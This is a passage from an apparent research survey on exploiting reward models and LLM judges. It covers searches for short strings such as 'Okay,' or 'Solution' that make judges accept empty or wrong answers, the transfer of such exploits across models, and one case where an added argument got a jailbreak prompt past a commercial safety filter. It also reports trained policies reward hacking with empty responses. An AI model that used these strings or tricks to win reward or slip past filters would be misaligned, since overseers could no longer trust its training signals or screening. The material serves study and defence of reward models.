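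The new models ranked ordinary test pairs almost as well as the old ones, with accuracy falling from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Training from scratch was important, because when the researchers only fine-tuned the existing Beavertails model on the new pairs, its accuracy dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

The robustness test used a language model to make responses wordier, or to misspell, repeat or capitalize the harmful words in them. The repaired models lost less accuracy than the originals on average, though capitalization was an exception. Because the published measure applies these edits to the chosen response of each pair, it tests whether the reward model still recognizes a preferred response when the wording is odd. It provides little evidence about whether exploits still work. In Gemini's ratings, policies trained on the repaired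 model's scores were about as harmless as before, or slightly more so.

Pathmanathan and Huang say that their method finds failures but doesn't explain them, and that generating every possible failure may be infeasible. They don't claim that the repaired model withstands every kind of paraphrase, and they suspect that any guarantee would have to come from the model's internal representations rather than from more text.

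### Beam search over a judge's own predictions

A judge that answers yes or no seems to give a search little to work with, but there is a graded quantity behind the verdict. Like any language model, the judge computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, define the logit gap as

$$F = z_{No} - z_{Yes}$$

"No" is $e^F$ times as likely as "Yes". At $F = 2$, "No" is 7.4 times as likely and the judge rejects the response. At $F = -1$, "Yes" is 2.7 times as likely and the judge accepts it.

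AdvJudge-Zero uses $F$ only to check exploits, not to propose them. It gives the model each of 50 questions from a benchmark, followed by a cue for the last step of a solution, and the model predicts how the text continues. A beam search keeps the most probable continuations at each length and extends only those. For each question, it keeps 300 strings of one token, 200 of two tokens, then 100, 50, 25, 10 and finally 5 strings of seven tokens, for a total of 690.

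Next, the method puts each string into the judge's usual prompt as the entire response and keeps it if $F$ is below zero. It then ranks the remaining strings by the number of questions on which each one flips the verdict to "Yes", using the average gap to break ties. A run takes 30 to 40 minutes on a single A100 processor for one judge and one benchmark, far less than training an Adv-RM attacker.

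The strings are short and fairly natural, because they come from a language model's own predictions. Li and colleagues measured their naturalness by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model is choosing among at each position. The most natural string in the pool for each question had a perplexity between 1 and 100. The best strings from GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a gradient-based attack, had perplexities between a million and 100 million. A model would write a three-token string with a perplexity of 10 about once in 1,000 tries, but one with a perplexity of a million only about once in $10^{18}$ tries.

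### What the 90% figure measures

Li and colleagues ran their search on six open judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using four benchmarks. The false positive rate exceeded 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. The ten hand-picked strings of Zhao and colleagues had average false positive rates of 54%, 61% and 72% on three of the benchmarks and 96.5% on the fourth, GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On GSM8K, the hand-picked strings had a higher rate than the search on one judge, Llama-3.2-3B (99% versus 69%).

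However, this rate counts a question as fooled if any string in the pool works on it, and the pools are much larger than ten. The effect of pool size is visible for Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH benchmark:

| Strings tried on each question | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| The top-ranked string | 32.7% |
| The 10 top-ranked strings | 61.5% |
| The 70 top-ranked strings | 71.0% |
| All 936 strings | 99.9% |
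| The 10 hand-picked strings | 68.0% |

The hand-picked strings did slightly better than the same number of strings from the search. The search's top-ranked strings tend to fool the judge on the same questions, so adding more of them helps little. On most of the remaining questions, only strings far down the list fool the judge. The search's advantage on this judge is therefore that it can easily produce hundreds of strings.

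For a policy in training, the rate for a single string matters more, because a policy tends to settle on one pattern and repeat it. Across 22 of the combinations, the average string fooled the judge on 38% of questions. Some strings worked much more often. The word "Okay," as the whole response led Qwen3-30B to accept between 50% and 87% of the answers it should have rejected, depending on the benchmark. The same judge accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers, so its ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem.

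### Replacing an answer and adding to one

In these tests, the string replaced the whole response. Li and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, in which the response stated a wrong answer in a stock phrase such as "Therefore, 12." followed by the string. Without a string, the judges accepted at most 2% of these responses. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for the five searched judges tested both ways.

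| Judge | String replaces the response | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |

The paper doesn't isolate the cause of the gap, but the most likely reason is that the judge's task is to compare the final answer in the response with a reference answer. If the response gives 12 and the reference gives 15, the two visibly contradict each other. If the response is only "Okay,", nothing contradicts the reference. The judge should still reject it, since its instructions call for a "No" when a solution is incomplete, but to do so it has to detect that something is missing. As an invented example, suppose the logit gap starts at $F = 1$ for a nearly empty response and $F = 6$ for a wrong answer. A string that lowers $F$ by 3 flips the first verdict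 but not the second, which still has $F = 3$.

Two features of the experiment probably widen the gap. The search selected strings for how well they work alone, and many of them are openings that make little sense after an answer. The second test also used smaller pools for most of these judges, with 344 to 531 strings, which lowers the success rate because one working string is enough to count as a success.

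Which test is more relevant depends on what a policy does during training. Li and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion parameters against Qwen3-30B as the judge, in 20 runs on two benchmarks. The judge wrongly rewarded 13,190 responses, and 88% of them were empty. One run accounted for 5,629. The policy dropped its answer, as in the replacement test, but its most common exploit was an empty response, which the search never tries because its shortest candidate has one token. A few hundred other responses resembled strings from the pool, such as variations on "You are a helpful assistant." A larger policy with 7 billion parameters solved more problems and exploited the judge less often, with 96 to 191 false positives among 8,000 responses in each of three runs.

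The search can also fail because of the text it proposes. Omni-Judge is a specialized judge for mathematics, so when Li and colleagues searched it directly, it mostly predicted plausible answers. Of 526 strings that flipped a verdict, 491 contained a correct answer to one of the test questions, and each of the remaining 35 worked on only one question. Strings from other models fooled the same judge on nearly every question in three of the four benchmarks, so the poor results of the direct search don't show that the judge is robust.

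### Gradient search on process reward models

Gradients describe the effect of small changes, but text has no small changes, because a token is either one word or another. Tiwari and colleagues get around this by letting each added position hold a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually. They start with wrong solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, and maximize

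$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau) \in B} R(q, \tau \oplus e) - \lambda \, \Omega(e)$$

Here $q$ is a problem, $\tau$ a wrong solution, $B$ the set of such pairs, and $e$ the added tokens, shared across all problems. $\Omega$ is the entropy of the mixtures, which is zero when each position holds a single token. The weight $\lambda$ rises a thousandfold over 1,000 steps, so the search can explore mixtures freely at first but must later converge to single tokens.

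Where the tokens go depends on how the model turns step scores into a reward. They go after the solution for the two Skywork models, which use the last step's score, and between the problem and the solution for the Qwen model, which uses the lowest step score. A step's score depends only on the text up to that step, so tokens after a wrong step can't raise its score.

The table shows average rewards before and after the search added 100 tokens. The researchers ran the search on eight solutions to problems from 2024, then tried the same tokens on eight solutions to problems from 2025.

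| Process reward model | Problems used in the search | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

One fixed string tripled the smallest model's reward for wrong solutions to new problems. The string consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Shorter strings were less effective, with 50 tokens bringing the held-out reward only to 0.529 and a single token to 0.335. The reward stayed fairly high when the researchers varied the tokens slightly, so the exploit doesn't depend on one exact string.

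Tiwari and colleagues explain the Qwen result by the minimum rule, under which raising one step's score pushes others down. Suppose a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, so the reward is 0.2. If the added tokens raise the second step to 0.6 but lower the third to 0.15, the reward falls even though the worst mistake now scores much higher. The rule also makes the search harder because the gradient at any moment comes only from the lowest-scoring step and doesn't show how a change would affect the other scores.

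That could mean that the minimum rule protects the model, or only that it defeats this kind of search. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation. The reward fell even on the eight problems that the search was optimizing for, and adding a single token lowered it from 0.658 to 0.355. Odd text between a problem and its solution may disrupt the model's scoring, in which case much of the drop has little to do with the minimum rule.

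More important, a policy trained on this model's scores did exploit it, as the first section noted. Within 100 training steps, it earned a reward of 1.0 for a single sentence announcing a step-by-step solution. The gradient search could not have found this exploit because it could only add to the wrong solution. Under the minimum rule, the easiest exploit is to remove the wrong step. Like the yes/no judges, the model resisted additions to a wrong answer but accepted a response with no answer. A search better suited to this target could delete steps, or it could replace the minimum with a smooth average that gives extra weight to low scores, so that every step contributes to the gradient.

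The result for Skywork-7B is harder to interpret. This model uses the last step's score, so the minimum rule can't explain the result. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to exploit with a simple string. But on the problems used in the search, strings of 100 tokens did no better than strings of 50 (0.346 against 0.352). Longer strings offer more possibilities, so this suggests that the search didn't find the best string. The researchers didn't train a policy against this model, so there is no second attack to compare with the search.

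### Proposing biases in plain language

The searches described so far produce individual texts, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) instead had a language model suggest biases of a reward model in words and refine them over several rounds. It found that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model often favors responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. *BiasScope* (2026) does something similar for judges that compare two responses. It adds known biases to the responses, collects the judge's explanations of its own mistakes, and has a second model look for new biases in those explanations.

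*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter test. The method starts with two responses to the same prompt and a scalar reward model's scores for them. A language model, the explainer, describes features that might account for the difference, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." Another language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The description passes if the lower-scoring response's score rises and the higher-scoring response's score falls.

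In one example, the equation is $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, whose solution is −1. RM-Mistral-7B gave a score of 4.8 to a worked solution that arrived at 24 and 2.4 to a bare answer of 4, both of which are wrong. The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model gives higher scores to step-by-step explanations. Adding such an explanation to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.6.

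He and colleagues train the explainer, but to describe the reward model rather than attack it. The explainer learns first from descriptions by GPT-4o, then from pairs of its own sets of descriptions, where one set passed both edits and the other didn't. The second stage uses DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Across three reward models and three explainers, 38% to 48% of the final descriptions passed both edits, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training and 19% to 23% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes.

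More than half of the explanations therefore still fail, and passing isn't strong proof that an explanation is correct. The test measures only the direction of each change, so a small accidental shift can count as a success. An edit may also change more than the feature it targets.

A larger problem is that a feature can raise the score because it makes the response better. Asked why cattle can fly, one response contradicted itself, mentioning wings or an ability to fly and then denying that cattle can fly naturally. Opening it with "No—cattle cannot fly" raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, as a clearer answer should. The edits show what a reward model favors, and someone still has to decide whether that is a mistake. He and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to help sort the features. From 50 pairs of responses, they arrived at six likely biases of RM-Mistral-7B:

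- padding with text that adds little
- polished or technical wording
- repetition of the user's own details
- extra applications that the user didn't ask about
- forceful wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

To test whether the biases were useful, the researchers wrote them into rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep ranking these below the chosen ones. On RewardHackBench, the exploit suite from the first section, this raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on an equal amount of general preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from additional training. For a Skywork model that began at 76.9%, training on the biases raised accuracy by 1.0 point and training on general data raised it by 0.6.

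### Access, readability and relevance to training

The four methods differ in what a tester needs and in the kind of exploit they find. The last column of the table is partly inference, because only the AdvJudge-Zero and gradient studies report which exploits a policy found when it trained against a model they had searched for weaknesses.

| Search | Access needed | Readability of the exploits | Would a trained policy produce them? |
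|---|---|---|---|
| REFORM | Scores for unfinished responses, plus two policies | Readable, with misspellings and odd capitals | Possibly. The tokens are likely ones, but for a policy trained on swapped labels |
| AdvJudge-Zero | The judge's next-token probabilities and logits | Short fragments, from "Okay," to chat formatting | Similar ones, yes, though trained policies mostly wrote nothing at all |
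| Gradient search | The model's weights | Strings of connecting words and formatting tokens | Unlikely. The search doesn't favor natural text, and the trained policies found other exploits |
| RewardExplainer | Scores for complete responses | Plain descriptions with edited examples | Likely for habits such as padding, but the study trained no policy to check |

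## How well exploits from one reward model work on others

Each search in the last two sections produced exploits for one reward model. Repeating such a search on every new model can take hours or days of computation, so testers would like to find exploits once and replay them on other models. Researchers who tried this report success rates from about zero to almost 100%. The rates vary partly because the reward models differ and partly because the researchers counted different things.

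### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has one row for each source model and one column for each target. The entry for source $i$ and target $j$ is the attack success rate of the source's exploits on the target:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of exploits in } E_i \text{ that fool model } j}{\text{number of exploits in } E_i}$$

Here $E_i$ is the set of exploits found by a search on model $i$. The diagonal entries, $T_{ii}$, are the success rates of exploits on the model they came from.

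Exploits may transfer better from one reward model to another than in the opposite direction. Suppose model A overrates both long answers and gibberish, while model B overrates only long answers. A search for exploits on B can find only long answers, which A also overrates, but a search on A may find gibberish, which B doesn't overrate.

An entry also depends on which attempts the tester puts into $E_i$. Suppose the tester makes 100 attempts on the source and 40 succeed. Of those 40, 20 also fool the target, and so do 6 of the 60 that failed on the source. The entry is 50% if $E_i$ holds only the successes and 26% if it holds every attempt. Both figures need to be compared with how often the target accepts the same wrong answers with no exploit added. If it accepts 10% of them, the exploits didn't cause all of the target's errors.

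### Scalar reward models

Bukharin and colleagues measured transfer among the three scalar reward models they attacked with Adv-RM. They found weak transfer involving Skywork-Gemma 27B and none between the two Nemotron models. They trained an attacker against each model, so they also report how well each attacker did on its own target, with success rates of 79% to 100% according to the human annotators.

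However, Adv-RM's reward discourages transfer. The attackers trained against Skywork-Gemma and Nemotron 340B earned more reward when a second model, Llama-Nemotron 70B, gave their responses lower scores, so their success rates on the 70B model should be close to zero by design. The attacker trained against the 70B model used an unpublished second model, so its exploits are a fairer test of transfer to Nemotron 340B, and they didn't transfer either.

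Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench without searching any reward model for exploits, so the suite has no source model and can't measure transfer directly. It shows whether reward models share weaknesses, which transfer requires. A language model wrote the flawed responses for the eight legal and policy patterns. In one pair about a tenant who withholds rent, for example, the flawed answer cites an invented Pennsylvania court decision. The pairs for the other five patterns come from LLMBar, an existing benchmark of instruction following. The table gives the share of test pairs in which a model failed to score the good response higher, for five of the 13 patterns and five of the eight models.

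| Flaw in the response | Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | InternLM2 1.8B | GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | RM-Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented legal sources | 66% | 6% | 56% | 15% | 10% |
| Missing caveats | 29% | 26% | 79% | 24% | 43% |
| Reasoning bent toward the user's wishes | 6% | 49% | 26% | 10% | 20% |
| Answer to a similar but different prompt | 42% | 42% | 14% | 21% | 55% |
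| Burden of proof reversed | 11% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 13 patterns, invented sources are the hardest for the smallest model and among the easiest for InternLM2. The GRM model usually prefers a response without caveats, but it is better than the other four models at detecting an answer to the wrong prompt. These differences are too large to be sampling error, which is about 6 percentage points for the legal patterns (62 to 70 test pairs each).

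The averages hide most of this variation. Over all 13 patterns, InternLM2 1.8B, RM-Mistral and the GRM model rank the good response higher in 70%, 71% and 74% of pairs, so a tester who saw only these figures would think they were about equally robust to the same patterns. Models with a common origin can also have different weaknesses. The GRM model and the larger Skywork model in the table both build on Llama-3.2 3B, yet missing caveats fool one in 79% of pairs and the other in 24%. The two Skywork models, which are from the same series, differ by 51 points on invented sources.

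### Process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues compared two families of process reward models but didn't test exploits found on one family against the other. They use "transfer" to mean that a token string found on one set of problems also works on new problems. Their study does provide indirect evidence about whether exploits work across models, because they trained a policy against a model from each family and the two policies learned different exploits.

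The policy trained on Skywork-1.5B's scores wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Its average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy on the competition problems never exceeded about 4%. The policy trained on the Qwen model's scores wrote only the opening sentence described in the previous section, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Neither exploit looks likely to work on the other model. The Qwen model's reward is its lowest step score, so an elaborate solution with one visible mistake should do badly. Skywork's reward estimates the chance of eventual success, and a single opening sentence gives little reason to raise that estimate. The paper doesn't report a test of this, which would have taken only a few minutes of scoring.

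Part of the Skywork exploit also depended on wording. On new problems, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.641 on average, against 0.246 for the policy before training. When the researchers rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. About 43% of the gain came from phrasing that this particular model rewarded.

The two families also reacted differently to corrupted solutions. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into a step, the reward fell by an average of 0.78 for the Qwen model and 0.15 for Skywork-7B, though the two models' scores aren't directly comparable. The paper gives conflicting results for mismatched questions, where the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated problem. Its text and plots show that Skywork's reward usually fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's barely changed, which would mean the models fail in opposite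 ways, but its summary statistics give average drops of 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen.

### The ten master keys on twelve judges

Results for the ten strings that Zhao and colleagues call master keys make up one row of a transfer matrix for judges. Qwen2.5-72B is the source judge because the reasoning openers, such as "Solution", came from a policy trained against it. The table shows false positive rates for nine of the twelve judges on five benchmarks, with one string as the entire answer.

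| Judge | Average over all strings and benchmarks | Highest rate for one string on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (source) | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The strings worked better on the two Llama judges than on the source, and much worse on a smaller judge from the source's family. Among Qwen2.5 judges, the false positive rate varied unevenly with size. It was lowest at half a billion parameters, where the judge's verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's, then rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The lowest rates in the study came from judges with specialized training, including two that Zhao and colleagues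 trained to resist such openers.

A low average can hide a severe weakness to particular strings. General-verifier, a specialized judge, accepted "Thought process:" for 87% of the AIME competition problems and a blank space for about half of them, but accepted "Solution" for only 0.1%. If a suite had tested only "Solution", this judge would have looked almost perfect. Results also depend on the benchmark. On average, Claude 4 accepted the strings for 28.2% of AIME problems and 4.7% of grade-school problems from GSM8K, while o1 accepted them for 0.4% of AIME problems and 17.6% of GSM8K problems.

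Changing the judge's prompt can affect the result more than switching to another model. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving Qwen2.5-72B with only the reference answer and the response. Its average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions. In another test, they had the judge reason before each verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's false positive rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate on a multi-subject benchmark from 51.4% to 5.3%. Each column of the matrix therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, and the results may not hold for another prompt.

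### Strings from a search on other judges

Li and colleagues collected the strings that AdvJudge-Zero found on general-purpose judges and tested them on four specialized judges. Each string again replaced the whole response, and a judge counted as fooled on a question if any of the strings worked.

| Target | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 96.5% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 49.5% |
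| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 2.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| Master-RM (hardened) | 2.3% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| General-verifier | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 3.8% |

The same pool fooled one specialized judge on nearly every mathematics question and another on almost none. Omni-Judge still accepted responses in which the string followed a stated wrong answer, at an average rate of 58.1%, while Qwen2.5-RLVR and Master-RM never did.

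For some targets, it mattered which model family the strings came from. Strings from Llama models fooled Omni-Judge, which is based on Llama 3, on 99.1% of questions, while a pool twice as large from other families fooled it on 30.4%. For Qwen3-30B the corresponding rates were 99.4% and 98.3%, so the source family made little difference. For Qwen2.5-RLVR they were 4.8% and 1.5%.

General-verifier's near-zero row does not show that it is robust. When Li and colleagues gave it strings that imitate chat formatting, it accepted them for 32% of MATH questions while still accepting 99% of correct answers. They conclude that the 4% figure measures how well exploits transfer to this judge, not how vulnerable it is. A policy trained on its verdicts also learned to exploit it.

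The two studies contradict each other on the master keys. Li and colleagues replayed the same ten strings and report that all ten together fooled general-verifier on 0% of MATH questions and Omni-Judge on 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues report 66.8% and 49.4% for the blank space alone. Under the same conditions, ten strings that include the blank space can't fool a judge less often than the blank space does alone, so the conditions must have differed. Zhao and colleagues used each specialized judge's default prompt, whereas Li and colleagues read the verdict from the judge's first token, and a difference like this is the most likely cause. The contradiction also weakens Li and colleagues' inference that Omni-Judge is vulnerable to their strings but not to the master keys.

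Li and colleagues also tried strings from a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter model that gives scores from 1 to 5. They used 100 rejected responses from RewardBench and counted a score of 4 or more as a failure. The average string raised the failure rate from 37.7% without an attack to 80.9%, so strings from a judge that gives yes/no verdicts also worked on a model that gives numerical scores. Both models are based on Llama, so the test doesn't show whether the strings would fool a scalar model with a different base.

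### A universal phrase and trained preambles

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) reported the earliest of these transfer results in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* They searched for one short phrase that would raise a judge's score when added to any text. The search tries every word in a large vocabulary, keeps the one that raises the average score most, then chooses the next word the same way. Running it on a large commercial judge would have been expensive, so they used FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and at most 40 summaries or 24 dialogue replies.

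They then added the finished phrases to texts for Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Phrases of about five tokens could make these larger judges return the maximum score regardless of the text's quality. Judges that compared two texts were much harder to fool than judges that scored one text at a time.

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) retested one of these phrases in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* and compared it with an attack that leaves no odd text in the response. They trained a small language model to write preambles, which are instructions that a second model receives before the user's question. The second model stays fixed and writes the response, which a judge, Command R+, scores from 1 to 10. This score is the preamble writer's reward.

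The table shows average scores for responses by Command R7B on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The researchers trained the preamble writer only with Command R+.

| Judge | No attack | Trained preambles | Raina and colleagues' phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 7.29 | 7.93 | 7.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | 7.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | 6.06 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | 8.94 |

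The preambles raised the scores given by all three new judges, and the gains were between half and three quarters as large as the gain on Command R+. Expert annotators, who didn't know which responses came from the attack, gave an average rating of 6.24 to responses with preambles and 6.22 to those without. On mathematics and reasoning questions, the share of correct final answers fell from 45.9% to 44.2% with preambles. The responses with preambles had clearer headings and paragraphs, which Alazraki and colleagues think may account for the higher scores.

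This is good evidence of transfer across developers, but the exploit is mild. The judges overrated ordinary responses by a few tenths of a point, whereas a master key receives full reward for an empty answer. On Arena-Hard, a different benchmark scored from 0 to 100, the preambles added 3.5 points with Command R+ as the judge and 1.2 points with GPT-4.

The phrase did not transfer in this test and instead lowered the average score from all three judges, including GPT-3.5, which Raina and colleagues had fooled. The new test used different tasks, and its judges wrote a critique before giving a score. The different results are another sign that transfer depends on the prompt and the task as well as the model.

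### Decision models

The largest replay experiment concerns typed decision models. Such a model reads some content and a question about it, then returns a probability, one of several listed options, or a level on a scale, without writing any text. Companies use these models to screen prompts or approve requests. They aren't reward models in these applications, but they do the same task as a judge.

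*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe, with twelve methods, including misspellings, false arguments and direct commands. A language model proposes edits to each question and improves them over several rounds, using Jev's answers to identify which edits bring it closer to a wrong decision. A separate review removes any edit that changes the correct answer, leaving 5,586 variants of 862 questions.

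On Jev itself, the full search worked much better than a single proposal. In a sample of 465 combinations of question and method, a single proposal reversed 13.1% of Jev's correct decisions and the full search reversed 43.2%. Over the whole set, the full search reversed 46.3%. Repeating an unchanged question gave a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time.

The researchers then tested the same variants on eight open decision models without further search. The variants reversed 34.0% to 51.7% of these models' correct decisions, and the rate was higher than on Jev for two of the models. The results varied greatly by method.

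| Method | Jev | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and other character edits | 24.1% | 6.7–12.7% |
| Evidence in a different order | 72.0% | 5.9–50.0% |
| Command to return a certain answer | 92.0% | 52.8–89.7% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 55.0–96.0% |
| A third party's opinion about the answer | 57.5% | 53.8–90.8% |
| Wrong options that closely resemble the right one | 8.3% | 17.3–83.9% |

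Flawed arguments and opinions transferred best, and they worked better on most of the open models than on Jev. Character edits and reordered evidence, the methods that relied most on the search, lost much of their effect. A successful character edit needed a median of 578 queries to Jev, compared with 24 for arguments and commands. The figures for reordered evidence are rough because only 25 questions on Jev qualified for that test.

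The near-miss options fooled Jev, the source model, in only 8.3% of cases, but they fooled one open model, which compares the meanings of question and option separately, in 83.9%. If the researchers had replayed only the variants that worked on Jev, they would have had very few near-miss options to try.

The experiment can't show how much the search on Jev helped against the other models, because Hu and colleagues tested the first proposals, before any search, only on Jev. Some of those proposals would presumably have fooled the open models too. Each open model's transfer rate also covers only the original questions it answered correctly, between 48.5% and 90.4% of them, so the rates are based on different sets of questions. Hu and colleagues call the transfer rates lower bounds, since searching directly on each model could only raise them.

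One variant also worked against a real product. Agentgateway, a program that filters traffic to language models, uses Jev to score incoming messages for jailbreaks and blocks any that score 2 or more. A known jailbreak prompt scored 2.5. When the researchers added an argument that the request concerned only the format of the answer, the prompt scored about 1.8 and passed in all three trials. The search had developed this argument using a different question put to Jev, although the researchers screened several variants on a copy of the filter before choosing this one.

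### Differences in design

These studies use different definitions of success, different baselines and different ways of selecting exploits.

| Study | What counts as success | Comparison without the exploit | Exploits replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | The target prefers the worse response | None for the transfer test | Responses that a second reward model scores low |
| Liu and colleagues | The good response doesn't score higher | None; guessing would give 50% | Flawed responses of 13 types, with no source model |
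| Zhao and colleagues | The judge accepts one string as the answer | Not needed, as the string contains no answer | Ten hand-picked strings |
| Li and colleagues, judges | Any string in the pool works | Only questions where the judge had rejected a wrong answer | Strings that fooled a source judge |
| Li and colleagues, LMUnit | A score of 4 or 5 | 37.7% | Strings that fooled a small Llama judge |
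| Alazraki and colleagues | A higher average score | Scores without preambles, plus human ratings | All output of the trained preamble writer |
| Hu and colleagues | A correct decision becomes wrong | Repeated questions, with at most 0.27% errors | All valid variants, including those that failed on Jev |

The way successes are counted can by itself produce large gaps between reported rates. The 99.4% for Omni-Judge on MATH requires only one success among many strings, while the 51.7% for the most vulnerable open decision model is an average over every variant. Hu and colleagues also report how many questions had at least one successful variant among the twelve methods. By that measure, the rates for the eight open models rise from 34.0–51.7% to 78.9–95.8%.

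The way a study selects exploits can raise or lower the measured transfer. Adv-RM keeps responses that another reward model rejects, which lowers it. AdvJudge-Zero ranks its strings by how many questions they work on, which favors general weaknesses over peculiarities of one question. The differences between targets within each study are still real, because all targets in the same table row faced the same exploits. These differences are often larger than those between studies. For example, one pool of strings fooled Omni-Judge on nearly all GSM8K questions and general-verifier on one in 10,000.

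## Why exploits carry over only in part

Two reward models trained for the same task share some mistakes but not others. An exploit found on one model works on the other only to the extent that it relies on shared mistakes. A search on one model keeps whatever raises that model's score, whether or not the other model makes the same mistake, so many of the exploits it finds probably rely on both kinds.

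### A linear example

This invented illustration shows how such a mixture behaves. Treat a response as a point in space, so that editing the response moves the point. Each reward model's score is the true quality plus an error, and the error grows as the point moves in a certain direction. For model $i$, that direction is

$$e_i = \sqrt{\rho}\, s + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, u_i$$

Here $s$ is shared by all models and $u_i$ is specific to model $i$. These vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the direction of true quality. The overlap between two models' errors is $e_A \cdot e_B = \rho$, a number between 0 and 1.

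Suppose an attacker can move the response a distance of 2. The best attack on model A moves it along $e_A$, which raises A's score by 2.0. Only the shared part of that move affects model B's score, which rises by $2\rho$, or 0.6 when $\rho = 0.3$. If the exploit also lowers true quality by one unit, and both scores drop by 1 as a result, model A still scores the new response above the original (2.0 − 1 = +1.0), but model B scores it below (0.6 − 1 = −0.4).

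An average of five other models also rejects this exploit, because each of them gains only 0.6. Attacking the average directly works better. Averaging preserves the shared part of the models' errors and partly cancels the private parts, so the average error has length $\sqrt{0.3 + 0.7/5} \approx 0.66$. An attack of size 2 therefore gains about 1.33, and the average prefers the exploit by 0.33.

The last column of the table supposes that exploits vary in how much quality they cost, with costs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5.

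| Scorer | Source of the exploit | Gain from errors | Net change at a cost of 1 | Success rate with varied costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Model A | 2.00 | +1.00 | 100% |
| Model B | Model A | 0.60 | −0.40 | 10% |
| Average of five other models | Model A | 0.60 | −0.40 | 10% |
| Average of five other models | The average itself | 1.33 | +0.33 | 83% |

When exploits are transferred to another model, their success rate falls faster than their score gain. On model B, they keep 30% of the score gain, but their success rate drops from 100% to 10%, because an exploit works only if its gain exceeds the score lost to lower quality. Two models' errors can therefore overlap considerably even when the transfer rate is low.

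Transferred exploits also make an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are combined, look more robust than it is. Exploits found on model A succeed 10% of the time against the average score of five models, while exploits found by searching against that average directly succeed 83% of the time.

Real reward models are more complicated than the example. The last step of a scalar reward model is linear, but the steps before it aren't. In the example, exploits also transfer equally well in both directions and each model has a single best exploit, but neither is true in general.

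### Equal accuracy, different errors

Private errors arise because preference data don't determine a single reward model. Many scoring rules rank the training pairs about equally well but disagree about other text. In 2022, D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification, where a training procedure gives reliable results on new data like its training data but variable results on other kinds of data.

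Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether reward models are underspecified in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each copy as a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

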